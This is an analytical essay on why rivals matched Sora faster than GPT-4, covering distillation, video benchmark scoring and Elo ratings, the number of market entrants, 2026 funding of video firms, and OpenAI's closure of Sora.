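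Conversations with ChatGPT users are an even less likely explanation. OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training run in early August 2022 and launched ChatGPT at the end of November, so those conversations could have influenced only the later adjustments to GPT-4. OpenAI did, however, have earlier data from developers who used GPT-3.

That leaves licensed and expert-written material, and the way OpenAI selected and prepared its text. OpenAI confirmed that it used licensed data but did not say which data or how much. The transcripts of a million hours of YouTube video may also have helped, but Google owned YouTube and still took about a year to match GPT-4. The best-supported conclusion is that rivals had enough text but may not have known how to choose from it as well as OpenAI did.

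### Why a model's text makes good training data

Language developers also had a source of data that the first video followers lacked: the leading model itself. Distillation works easily with text because a model's answer has the same form as ordinary training data. The developer sends prompts to the stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to predict the replies one token at a time:

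loss = −average of log p_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the t-th token of the teacher's reply, and p_θ is the probability the student assigns to that token given the tokens before it. This is the usual loss for training a language model, so the developer needs no new method and no access to the teacher's parameters.

Reasoning traces, the long working that a reasoning model writes out before its answer, are especially useful for training a student model. The answer to a competition problem may be just a three-digit number, which doesn't show how to solve the problem. A trace of 5,000 tokens gives the student 5,000 predictions to learn from, including those where the teacher corrected a mistake or changed its approach. In mathematics and programming, the developer can also check the final answers and discard traces that led to wrong ones.

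When DeepSeek released R1, it measured the benefit of training on another model's output. It fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated by R1. The fine-tuned model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. The same base model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly instead.

Much smaller sets can be useful for narrow purposes. *OfficeTown* (2026) trained a model for office work on 2,202 complete records of DeepSeek-V4-Flash carrying out tasks. It removed records that were too long or had formatting problems, but did not check whether the teacher model had succeeded. Almost any company could collect a couple of thousand examples through an ordinary paid account.

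Rivals took three times as long to match GPT-4 as to match Sora, even though they had more access to GPT-4's outputs. They could prompt GPT-4 from its first day, but for almost ten months they had only selected clips from Sora. Differences in access to outputs therefore can't explain why Sora's abilities spread faster.

One reason is that early distillation copied style better than ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. People often rated these models' answers as highly as ChatGPT's, but the models barely improved on tasks that the examples didn't cover. The paper concluded that improving the base model would help more than further imitation. Companies trying to match GPT-4 therefore still needed an expensive training run of their own.

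Distillation is also a poor explanation for R1, because OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning and DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without worked examples. DeepSeek has acknowledged that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. That could have given R1 a better starting point, but those answers would not have included o1's hidden reasoning.

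### The accusations of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

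Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

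Neither side has published evidence that settles how much distillation contributes. Distillation may help explain why the best Chinese open-weight language models were only about three months behind at the end of 2026. But a company cannot copy a model's answers until that model is available, so one that relied entirely on distillation would always be behind.

### Whether video models learn from each other's videos

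There is little public evidence that leading video developers train on their rivals' clips, though such clips can be collected. The GenVideo dataset, which *Physics-Driven Spatiotemporal Modeling for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2025) uses, contains 1.05 million generated videos from 19 models, including Sora, Pika and Runway's Gen-2. But researchers built it to train programs that recognise AI-generated video, not video generators.

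Cost alone would not prevent the practice. Tencent fine-tuned HunyuanVideo on about a million clips, and generating that many would cost $20,000 to $170,000 at the 2 to 17 cents per clip estimated earlier for open models.

Quality is a bigger obstacle to training on generated video. The student model can pick up the teacher's errors, such as objects that change shape, whereas real footage is plentiful and obeys the laws of physics. Alibaba filtered generated images out of Wan's training data because they made the model worse.

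But selection can make synthetic material useful. Nvidia carefully screened the synthetic images that made up 36% of the image mixture in a later stage of training for *Cosmos 3*. ByteDance added a few million videos made with 3D graphics software to Seaweed's training data to improve camera movement and human motion. Because these videos didn't come from another video model, they did not carry over its mistakes.

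A finished clip also reveals less about how to make it than a reasoning trace does about how to solve a problem. When ByteDance made a faster version of *Seedance 1.0*, it trained the new model partly to match a teacher model's noise predictions during generation. That requires running the teacher's network, which ByteDance could do with its own model but not with a rival's closed one. ByteDance also had people compare videos from different stages of its own model's development, and used their choices to train the models that scored its output.

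Video developers learn from other companies' language models. Nvidia captioned the clips for Cosmos-Predict2.5 with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, and started the two larger Cosmos 3 models from the weights of Qwen3-VL. ByteDance built Seedance's prompt rewriter on another Qwen model. *Omni-Captioner* (2025) used models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba to produce captions for training a model that describes sound and video in detail. These tools now make video data easier to prepare, but they all appeared after Sora's first rivals had launched.

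## How quality is judged, and whether loose tests make rivals look equal

The fourth premise is that people judge video loosely, so a rival can seem to have caught up with Sora while its model is still worse. This premise combines two claims. The first is that video quality is hard to measure, which could make the measured lag either too long or too short. The second is that observers accepted a lower standard for calling two models equal in video than in language, which would make the measured video lag too short.

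Strong evidence supports the first claim, because video tests often disagree about which of two models is better. The second claim is partly right. A stricter standard could lengthen Sora's four-month lag to eight or even eleven months, but one of the strictest tests ranks Sora below older models.

### How people judged video in 2024

Companies introduced their video models with clips they had chosen themselves. Such clips show how good a model can be, but not how often it is that good. Suppose one model makes a good clip in 10% of attempts and another in 30%. If each company tries a prompt 20 times and publishes the best result, the weaker model has an 88% chance of producing at least one good clip and the stronger model has a 99.9% chance, so their published clips would look much the same.

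Researchers also had an automatic measure, the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). A neural network first turns each video into a list of numbers that describe its content and movement. FVD then compares a collection of real videos (r) with a collection of generated ones (g):

FVD = ‖m_r − m_g‖² + trace(C_r + C_g − 2(C_r C_g)^½)

Here m is the average list for a collection, and C describes how the numbers vary together. A low FVD means the two collections are statistically similar. But FVD does not measure whether the events in a clip are what should have happened. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) points out that FVD does not penalise physically implausible actions. The survey *Bridging Text and Video Generation* (2025) also finds FVD and similar measures too limited to assess a video model as a whole.

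*VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) offers a more detailed alternative, dividing video quality into 16 dimensions, such as flicker, smoothness of motion and whether the right objects appear. Each dimension has its own prompts and automatic measurement, and the researchers checked the results against people's preferences. The figures on VBench's public leaderboard imply that the total score gives visual quality four times as much weight as agreement with the prompt.

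| Model | Version or test date | VBench total | Clips with substantial motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway Gen-2 | December 2023 version | 80.58% | 18.89% |
| Kling | July 2024 version | 81.85% | 46.94% |
| Runway Gen-3 | July 2024 version | 82.32% | 60.14% |
| Luma | tested January 2025 | 83.61% | 44.26% |
| Sora | tested January 2025 | 84.28% | 79.91% |

Gen-2 is older than the Sora preview, and fewer than a fifth of Gen-2's clips contain much motion, yet its total score is less than four points below Sora's. A nearly still clip can't flicker or jerk much, so Gen-2 scores higher than Sora for smoothness, at 99.58% versus 98.74%.

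Small changes in procedure can affect scores more than the choice of model. When the testers used rewritten, more detailed prompts, the score of Alibaba's Wan 2.2 rose from 82.61% to 84.23%, more than the gap between Gen-2 and Kling. Open-Sora 2.0 went from 81.71% to 84.34% in 17 days, finishing just above Sora. The main change was in the share of its clips with substantial motion, which rose from 21% to 71%.

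A company could come close to Sora on VBench without having an equally good model. By March 2025, *VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was warning that leading models had come close to the maximum on many of the older measures.

### What a rating gap means

Public voting has since become the most visible way to rank video models. By 1 December 2026, Arena had collected 983,988 votes on 51 text-to-video models.

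An Elo-type rating assumes that each model has a strength of 10^(rating/400), and that its chance of winning a vote is its share of the two models' combined strength. That is where the formula for the win rate comes from:

win probability = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The gap is the model's rating minus its opponent's. On the December board the leader, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, had 1,541 points and MiniMax's H3, the best open model, had 1,456. The gap is 85 points, so:

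- 85/400 = 0.2125
- 10^(−0.2125) ≈ 0.613
- 1/(1 + 0.613) ≈ 0.62

The leader should win about 62% of votes between the two, and H3 the other 38%.

Arena also describes H3 as having "95% of the frontier score", which makes it sound only 5% worse than the leader. The percentage is meaningless because the formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Arena could subtract 1,000 from every rating without changing any prediction, and H3 would then have 456 points to the leader's 541, or 84%. If Arena subtracted 1,400, H3 would have 40%.

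A second voting site shows that the zero point is arbitrary. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 Pro has exactly 1,000 points, with no margin of error, because the site measures the other models from it. Arena gives the same model 1,257. But the gap between it and its successor, Seedance 2.0, is similar on both sites. The newer model is 211 points higher on one and 223 on the other, which means it wins 77% or 78% of votes against the older one.

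The same win rate can reflect different gaps in quality. A model could win 62% of votes by being slightly better on every prompt, or by being clearly better on 24% of prompts while voters saw no difference on the other 76% and split evenly (24% + 38% = 62%). If the 24% were the difficult prompts, a site that used only those would show the model winning every vote. Including easy prompts would then make the models look more equal than they are on hard ones.

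### The same problem in language

GPT-4 and o1 were tested on questions with right and wrong answers, so a weaker model could not look equal. On MMLU, for example, the best model from outside OpenAI scored almost 16 points below GPT-4.

The same models differed less when judged by people's preferences. GPT-3.5 won about 30% of comparisons with GPT-4, despite its far lower bar exam score, and people did not prefer o1-preview for every kind of writing, despite its large lead in mathematics. Raters also liked the small models that Gudibande and colleagues trained to imitate ChatGPT, though these models had not gained much ability. Judged only by such ratings, ChatGPT's rivals would have seemed to catch up within months.

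Arena runs several leaderboards for language models, so looser and stricter tests can be compared at a single date. The figures below come from IT之家's summary for 9 to 15 November 2026. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps.

| Board | Leader | Best Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,526 | Kimi K3, 1,487 | 39 points (the leader wins 56% of votes) |
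| Front-end development | Claude Fable 5.2, 1,838 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 1,687 | 151 points (70%) |
| Agent tasks | Claude Fable 5.2, 30.48% | Tencent's Hy4, 5.75% | 24.73 percentage points |

The gap is smallest in chat, where almost any fluent answer is acceptable. It is much wider in front-end development, where voters can see whether a web page works. The best Chinese model ranks 18th on the agent board. That board uses a "net improvement" percentage instead of an Elo rating, so its gap can't be converted into a share of votes.

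The leaders differ between boards, which could distort the comparison. Following one pair of models avoids this problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro by 22 points in chat, enough to win 53% of votes, and by 128 points in front-end development, enough for 68%. On agent tasks they score 19.51% and 4.83%. (The board lists Opus at a lower effort setting for chat than for the other two tasks.)

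This supports the idea that looser tests make rivals look more equal, but the boards also measure different skills. Moonshot may really be closer to Anthropic in conversation than in programming. If so, chat votes are a fair test of chat and are misleading only when used to judge the models' other abilities.

### Whether strict tests show a lead for Sora

If loose judging had hidden Sora's lead, a strict test should reveal it. Motamed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built a test called Physics-IQ by filming 66 real experiments, such as a chain of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed each one twice from each of three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos.

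The model receives a description and either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of that opening. It then generates the next five seconds, and software compares the result with what really happened. The simplest of the four measurements is:

overlap = area where both videos show movement / area where at least one does

Two others also account for when the movement happens or how much there is, and the fourth compares the pixels directly. The researchers scaled the combined score so that two real recordings of the same experiment would score 100.

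They also gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of videos, one real and one generated, and asked it to pick the generated one. If a model's videos look real, Gemini's success rate should fall towards 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

| Model | Physics-IQ score | How often Gemini spotted the generated video |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet (several opening frames) | 29.5 | 77.3% |
| Lumiere (several opening frames) | 23.0 | 86.9% |
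| Runway Gen-3 (one frame) | 22.8 | 74.8% |
| Sora (one frame) | 10.0 | 55.6% |

Sora's videos looked by far the most realistic, but it had the lowest physics score of the eight systems in the study. Runway, one of the companies that followed Sora within about four months, scored more than twice as high. Google had presented VideoPoet and Lumiere before the Sora preview, so by this test OpenAI had no lead. VideoPoet scored 20.3 even when it received a single frame, as Sora did, so extra frames do not explain why it outscored Sora.

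Sora's low score, however, partly reflects a failure to follow directions. Sora often cut to a new camera angle despite instructions to keep the camera still, and every cut counts as movement in the wrong place. Motamed and colleagues expected its score to rise substantially if a later version kept the camera still. The two highest-scoring models also came from Google, whose researchers designed the test. Luma is missing because its terms of use prohibited benchmarking.

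VBench-2.0 also found no general lead for OpenAI. Zheng and colleagues compared Sora with Kling 1.6, HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX-1.5, an open model. They used 18 dimensions, with about 70 prompts for each. For many dimensions, an AI model answers questions about the clip, such as whether the food became smaller after someone took a bite.

Kling scored higher than Sora on 14 of the 18 dimensions. Sora was best at keeping people's clothes the same (98%, against 92% for Kling) and at producing varied clips from one prompt (67% against 53%). It did worst of the four on changes of state such as melting and evaporation (43%, against 59% for Kling). When a prompt asked for an object to change colour or size, Sora managed it 8% of the time and Kling 19%.

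These results do not show that Kling had overtaken Sora by June 2024, because the version tested, Kling 1.6, came later. The researchers also ran Sora at low resolution. They used a separate program to expand the prompts for the other three models, while Sora relied on its own, and they suggest that the expanded prompts may explain part of the difference in physics.

Some of the hardest dimensions didn't distinguish the models. For stories with several scenes, all four scored between 10% and 12%. A test can make models look equal by being too hard as well as too easy.

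### Strict tests of newer models

*WorldReasonBench*, from May 2026, gives models an opening image and an instruction, such as showing what happens when someone pulls a tablecloth away quickly. It has 436 cases, each with five to seven questions about the resulting video. An AI model answers the questions from what it can see, and another marks the answers. The score is:

score = A^0.8 × D^0.2

A is the accuracy on all questions, and D is the accuracy on questions about the order and causes of events. Seedance 2.0 had an A of 41.2% and a D of about 34.6%, for a combined score of 39.8%. Including D separately lowers the score of a model that draws the right objects but gets the process wrong.

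Fifteen trained annotators also rated the videos for reasoning, consistency and appearance, and the researchers turned these judgements into Elo-type ratings.

| Model | Score | Rating from the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 39.8% | 1,471 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 35.3% | 1,253 |
| Sora 2 (8-second clips) | 34.3% | 1,118 |
| Kling | 32.7% | 1,240 |
| Wan 2.6 | 32.4% | 1,211 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 (open weights) | 17.9% | 911 |
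| Wan 2.2 (open weights) | 17.5% | 953 |
| LTX-2.3 (open weights) | 16.8% | 587 |

On this strict test, the closed models score about twice as high as the open ones, and the margins of error do not overlap. But among the closed models, only Seedance stands out. Sora 2, Veo, Kling and Wan 2.6 are within three points of each other, which is too close to rank them reliably. Loose judging therefore isn't the only reason these four companies' models look about equal.

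Human judgement also need not be a loose test, because trained annotators can find large differences between models when they look for mistakes on prompts that provoke them. Their ratings put Seedance 2.0 ahead of Wan 2.2 by 518 points, equivalent to winning about 95% of comparisons. The order of their ratings closely matched that of the automatic scores, with a rank correlation of 0.955, where 1 means an identical order.

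Replacing people with an AI judge was less successful. An AI model shown pairs of videos ranked Sora 2 first, while the annotators had ranked it fifth. The model saw only eight frames from each video. Sora's clips were longer, so those frames covered more events, which seems to have led the judge to overrate their reasoning. The judge agreed with people 89% of the time when they saw a large difference between two videos, but only 47.5% of the time when the difference was small, as it often is between a leader and a close follower.

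No public test of this kind compares the best open model of late 2026 with its closed rivals. *Can MiniMax-H3 Reason About the Physical World?* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested H3 on 517 tasks that require it to infer something missing from the prompt. In one, the sound of a cup breaking indicates which of three cups has fallen off a table. H3 succeeded in 42% of the tasks overall and in 27% of those that required it to use sound to resolve an ambiguity in an image. The paper tested no other model, so we can't tell from these figures whether H3 is further behind its closed rivals than its 85-point deficit in votes suggests.

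### Strict tests that disagree

Results from other 2026 tests conflict on how close the leading companies are. Two broadly match the results above. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), Sora 2 scored 0.78 and Veo 3 scored 0.80, which is within the margin of error, and both were far ahead of the open models Wan 2.1 and Cosmos-14B. In *Sci-VBench* (2026), which uses science prompts, human evaluators' scores averaged 3.18 for Gemini Omni Flash, 3.06 for Alibaba's HappyHorse 1.1 and 2.68 for Sora 2. Arena's voters also put Gemini Omni Flash well ahead of OpenAI's best video model.

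Stricter tests don't always show larger gaps, though. Arena's voters put Seedance 2.0 above Veo 3.1 by 116 points, which means Seedance would win about 66% of votes between the two. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026), which tests whether models can solve problems by generating a video, gave them nearly equal scores, 3.55 for Veo and 3.52 for Seedance.

Sometimes the ranking of models depends on the measurement, so a company could truthfully advertise whichever result favors it. *RigidBench* (2026) compares generated videos with reference videos of solid objects in motion. The two versions of Seedance 2.0 followed the objects' paths most accurately, but their frames were the least similar to the reference overall. On path accuracy, Seedance 2.0 Fast beat each model outside the Seedance family on at least 65% of examples. On overall similarity, both Seedance versions lost to each of those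 models on at least 91% of examples.

Rankings also depend on how a test scores failed requests. The Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026), in *中国AI视频模型比拼*, reported an October image-to-video ranking by the testing group SuperCLUE. H3 came first with 71.46 points, ahead of Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash with 67.38, the reverse of their order in Arena's text-to-video votes. But SuperCLUE gave no points when a safety filter or a limit on clip length stopped a model from answering, and this affected Google's model. That rule makes sense for a customer who needs the video, but it makes the score a poor measure of the quality of the videos a model does produce.

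*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Physics-IQ, is the most thorough check of a video test. It found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in the recordings of 59. The researchers corrected both problems, wrote prompts to suit each model and changed the scoring. After these changes, four of the 15 pairs among the six models they tested changed order. Wan 2.2 dropped from first to third, and xAI's Grok Imagine Video took the lead with a score of 34.8.

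Sora 2's results varied even more. In tests from April 2026, it scored 15.7 with the original prompts and 26.5 with the improved ones, mainly because the camera moved less. In October 2025, shortly after its launch, a single run under the same product name and with the original prompts had scored 40.6. That was higher than any model's score in the April comparison, where Sora 2 ranked fifth of six. Rädsch and colleagues repeated their tests to check that the decline was real, but its cause is unknown.

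Testers can reverse the ranking of two companies' video models by rewording the question or choosing another scoring formula. Those changes cannot make a wrong answer to an AIME problem right, although mathematics and programming tests have flaws too, such as questions that leak into the training data.

### When viewers' preference is the capability

A defender of voting could reply that none of this matters for entertainment. People watch an advertisement or a short comedy clip for its effect on them, so a ball that falls slightly too slowly is harmless if nobody notices. If viewers like two companies' clips equally, the follower has caught up as a commercial competitor.

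This is a good argument about individual clips. If viewers' choices didn't reflect the results of a test for video models, the test would be measuring something customers weren't buying. So the four-month lag may be about right for someone who wanted a striking ten-second clip in June 2024.

It is weaker for people who make videos professionally. They need the same character in every shot, the right product on the table and a clip that follows the script, and they pay for failed attempts. If a fraction p of clips is usable, a creator needs 1/p attempts on average. At 80 cents a clip, the median price Arena lists for H3, a usable clip costs $2 on average if 40% are usable and $4 if 20% are. A voter who sees one clip from each model does not see that difference in cost.

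In November, the Chinese technology outlet 光锥智能 (2026) tried to test this directly in *实测*. Its reporter gave Kling 4.0, Seedance 2.5, Vidu Q4 Preview and Wan 3.0 the same detailed scripts and judged which model could most reliably deliver a usable video. Seedance was best at acting and at a nine-step dance, in which Kling left out a move. Wan was best at reproducing the reference pictures of props. Kling did best with a Newton's cradle, a row of hanging steel balls that pass momentum to one another, while the balls in Vidu's and Wan's videos flew about. None of the four produced a convincing video of spaghetti being wound around a fork.

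This was one reporter's judgement of a few clips, so it can't establish a ranking. But it does show that ordinary viewers can see physical errors in scenes such as fights and meals, which are common in entertainment. Physical accuracy and viewer preference therefore overlap more than the reply implies.

OpenAI and Nvidia have both presented video models as simulators of the world, and the reply also fails for that larger ambition. A robot trained in a simulation needs objects to move correctly, however attractive they look, and the votes do not measure correct movement.

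### How much of the four-month lag came from the test

The lag between Sora and its rivals can be recalculated using different tests of equality, always counting from Sora's preview on 15 February 2024. The table lists the first rival known to have passed each test.

| Test of equality | First rival to pass | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Observers' impressions of published clips | Google's Veo or Kuaishou's Kling | 3 to 4 months |
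| Meta's preference tests | Meta's Movie Gen, October 2024 | under 8 months |
| VBench total | Alibaba's Wan 2.1, January 2025 | about 11 months |
| Physics-IQ | Google's VideoPoet, December 2023 | negative |

Rivals took about twelve months to match GPT-4, about eight months longer than rivals took to catch up in video generation. That difference would be half as large if video quality were judged by Meta's preference tests, and it would nearly disappear under VBench. Using Physics-IQ would make it larger.

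The two longer lags are probably overestimates. The public had no access to Sora in October 2024, so Meta had to compare its model with clips that OpenAI had selected. Those clips set a harder standard than average Sora clips would, and an earlier follower might have passed a fairer test. The VBench figure compares Wan with the version of Sora that OpenAI released in December 2024, not the one it had previewed ten months earlier. The lag from that release was 30 days. Wan also led Sora by only 0.4 points, and Alibaba had generated the clips for its own entry.

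Loose judging therefore explains some, plausibly up to half, of the difference between how quickly rivals caught up in video and how quickly they caught up with GPT-4. A more precise estimate would require blind comparisons between the February 2024 version of Sora and the models of that summer, but nobody outside OpenAI could run those comparisons.

The o1 case limits how much this explanation can account for. Rivals matched o1 on problems with checkable answers in four to eight and a half months, on the stricter measures. A capability can evidently spread quickly even when tests can measure exactly how far behind the followers are.

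## Who entered the video market, and why OpenAI left it

The fifth premise is that many companies with enough money to train a video model entered the market at about the same time. More attempts should lead to an earlier first success, which could have shortened Sora's catch-up lag. At least eleven companies were developing video generators in 2024, but having that many probably shortened the lag by only about three months.

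The five premises also leave out that OpenAI, which once led in video generation, closed Sora in 2026, when several rivals had better models and OpenAI wanted the chips for other work.

### Why more attempts bring an earlier success

Suppose that matching a new model takes a company between 4 and 20 months, that every length of time in this range is equally likely, and that one company's progress has no effect on another's. A single company then takes 12 months on average. If n companies try, the chance that none of them has finished by month t is:

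((20 − t)/16)^n

Adding up this chance from month 4 to month 20 gives the average wait for the fastest company:

average wait = 4 + 16/(n + 1) months

| Companies trying | Average wait for the fastest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months |
| 3 | 8 months |
| 7 | 6 months |
| 15 | 5 months |

The first few extra companies make the most difference. Going from one company to three saves four months, while going from seven to fifteen saves only one month.

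The saving is much smaller if all the companies face the same bottleneck. Suppose each one must wait eight months for chips and then needs between zero and eight months more. One company still takes 12 months on average, but the fastest of fifteen now takes 8.5 months instead of 5. More entrants could even lengthen the wait by competing for the same chips and researchers.

### The entrants of 2024

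The companies fall into three groups. The table leaves out several smaller developers, such as StepFun and Lightricks.

| Company | Group | Earlier work, before the Sora preview |
|---|---|---|
| Runway | start-up | Gen-1 and Gen-2 video models, 2023 |
| Pika | start-up | public video generator, 2023 |
| Shengshu | start-up | U-ViT, an image design by one of its researchers, 2022 |
| Luma | start-up | mainly tools for making 3D scenes |
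| MiniMax | start-up | mainly language models |
| Kuaishou | short-video platform | research on animating still images, 2023 |
| ByteDance | short-video platform | MagicVideo, 2022 |
| Google | large technology company | Imagen Video, 2022; W.A.L.T and VideoPoet, 2023 |
| Meta | large technology company | Make-A-Video, 2022; Emu Video, 2023 |
| Alibaba | large technology company | open text-to-video model, 2023 |
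| Tencent | large technology company | VideoCrafter, 2023 |

The platforms and large technology companies could pay for video research out of their other income, but the start-ups had to raise money, and most had raised fairly little. Runway raised $141 million in June 2023 from investors including Google and Nvidia. Pika announced $55 million that November, and Luma raised $43 million in January 2024. MiniMax, which also had language models to train, reportedly raised $600 million in March 2024.

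Those sums were enough to train a video model. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, training Meta's Movie Gen would have cost at most about $4.4 million, or a tenth of what Luma raised. At the same rates, GPT-4's final training run would have cost about $28 million. Luma could have paid for one such run, but would have had little left for staff, data or failed experiments.

Low training costs therefore partly explain the number of entrants, so treating the two as separate causes counts some of the same effect twice.

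### Who was imitating Sora

Eight of the eleven companies had published video research or released a video product before February 2024. Of these, Google and Runway matter most for the catch-up lag. Both had already built several generations of video models. Google showed a system comparable to Sora about three months after the preview, and Runway did so after about four. The lag would still have been about three months if nobody had started a video project in response to Sora.

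The Sora preview may still have made both companies move faster. Either could have given its video team more chips after seeing it, but neither has said whether it did. Google presented Veo at its annual developer conference, so the launch date depended partly on the conference schedule.

Kuaishou's start date for Kling is harder to establish. Its researchers published I2V-Adapter, a method for animating a still image with an existing diffusion model, in December 2023, but this does not show that they had started on Kling. Kuaishou announced Kling 112 days after the Sora preview. That was long enough to train a video model on a few thousand chips, but it would have left very little time to collect and caption the footage, build an autoencoder and run experiments. Kuaishou had probably done much of this groundwork already and scaled it up after February 2024.

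Some of the later entrants are better described as imitators. Synced's *AI Video Generation Race Shifts from Capability to Profitability, Challenging Sora's Dominance* describes start-ups and large companies in China and elsewhere rushing into video after the preview. These companies increased the number of firms at the frontier but arrived too late to affect the lag.

### How much the number of attempts mattered

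Going by launch dates, Google took about three months to show a model comparable to Sora. Kuaishou, Luma and Runway took about four, Meta almost eight, Tencent nearly ten and Alibaba about eleven. The average, about six months, is a rough estimate of how long OpenAI would have stayed ahead if only one of these seven companies, chosen at random, had entered. With all seven competing, it stayed ahead for about three months.

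So having many entrants saved about three months. The estimate could be too low, because it leaves out companies that tried and never caught up. It also relies on the loose judgement that all seven models were about as good as Sora.

GPT-4 had fewer challengers. In March 2023 the strongest were Google, Meta and Anthropic, which had all trained large language models and could obtain thousands of chips. Two start-ups, Inflection and Elon Musk's xAI, joined them that year, and Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June. Baidu and Alibaba had money and language models, but US export controls had restricted their access to the best chips since October 2022.

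In the example above, the average lag is 8 months with three companies and about 5.3 months with eleven. That difference is under three months, but GPT-4's lag was about eight months longer than Sora's. The number of entrants can't explain the rest, even counting only three serious challengers to GPT-4. A shared bottleneck, probably the engineering needed to train reliably at GPT-4's scale, would explain why having several challengers helped so little.

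The o1 case fits the premise fairly well. By September 2024 several companies had a suitable base model, and within about four months Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google had released models that wrote out long reasoning.

### The money in 2026

Companies could enter the video market cheaply in 2024, but staying near the top has become expensive. In 2026, Kling raised more from outside investors than all the start-ups in the table combined raised in the rounds listed above. *198亿到账！AI视频最大单笔融资诞生* (李, 2026) reports that the deal closed on 30 October and investors paid in 19.8 billion yuan, about $2.9 billion. Reuters' *Alibaba, Tencent back Kuaishou's Kling AI in $2.8 billion fundraise* gives Kling's agreed value as $15 billion before the investment, which makes about $18 billion including the new money.

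Demand for the shares was strong but limited. Kuaishou first discussed a valuation of $20 billion, then lowered it to suit the market, according to Bloomberg's *General Atlantic in Talks to Lead Round for China’s Kling AI* (2026). *可灵AI198亿元融资落地* (徐, 2026) explains that two related investors later failed to pay in full, which left the round about 645 million yuan short of its limit.

The valuation may also be higher because the investors have protection that ordinary shareholders lack. Lee's *Kling valued at $18 billion* reports that they can ask for their money back with 8% annual interest if Kling has not listed on a stock exchange by 30 October 2031. On 19.8 billion yuan over five years, simple interest would bring the repayment to about 28 billion yuan.

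Stock market investors were apparently less optimistic. 光锥智能 pointed out in November that Kling's valuation was higher than the market value of all of Kuaishou, which still owns about two-thirds of Kling.

Other companies raised money in the same year:

- Shengshu raised $500 million.
- Sand AI, a Chinese start-up, announced $200 million on 5 November, its third round of the year.
- AISphere, another Chinese video company, added 100 million yuan in mid-October.
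- Utopai, an American start-up, became a unicorn (a private company worth at least $1 billion), according to The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off*.

Kling needed so much money because its losses were growing. Lee reports a net loss of 1.9 billion yuan on revenue of 1.1 billion in 2025, after a loss of 500 million in 2024. Revenue reached 650 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026 and more than 850 million in the second, but brokers expected no growth in the third, according to DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏*. *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (胡, 2026) cites a forecast that Kling will not break even in any quarter until the end of 2028.

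Video generation has also been expensive for Kling's parent company, Kuaishou. It lost 959 million yuan in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of 4.5 billion a year earlier. 凤凰网's *从狂赚45亿到巨亏近10亿，互联网巨头股价大跌76%* (2026) reports that research spending rose 41.9% to 5.2 billion yuan, mainly because of Kling. Spending on video explains only part of the swing to a loss, since Kuaishou's income from advertising and live streaming also fell.

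Kuaishou planned 26 billion yuan of capital spending for 2026, more than double the 2025 figure, mostly on computing power for Kling and its other large models. 每日经济新闻's *快手三季报B面* (2026) adds that the company had spent most of this by mid-year and would rent more of Kling's computing power from then on. ByteDance planned to spend about 200 billion yuan, nearly eight times as much, though this covers all of its AI work and infrastructure.

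This makes the next leader in video less likely to face as many challengers as OpenAI did in 2024. A start-up can still train a model of Sora's original quality for a few million dollars, but customers now have much better models to choose from.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora, which by then consisted of the Sora 2 model and a social app for sharing clips, both launched in September 2025. The website and app closed on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the end date for the API, which let other companies' software use the model. OpenAI also decided against offering video generation in ChatGPT.

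OpenAI's main stated reason for leaving was a shortage of computing power. A spokesperson said that "as we focus and compute demand grows", the Sora team would continue research on simulating the world for robotics, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company needed to "concentrate our compute" on automated researchers and companies, according to Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that a week before the announcement, Fidji Simo, the head of applications, told staff that OpenAI was pausing all "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business customers.

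OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a more technical explanation in an interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said OpenAI did not have enough compute even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. He also said it was hard to keep developing both Sora and the GPT models because Sora is "a different branch of the tech tree." OpenAI kept image generation in ChatGPT because it uses the GPT architecture and so benefits from the same research and engineering as the language models.

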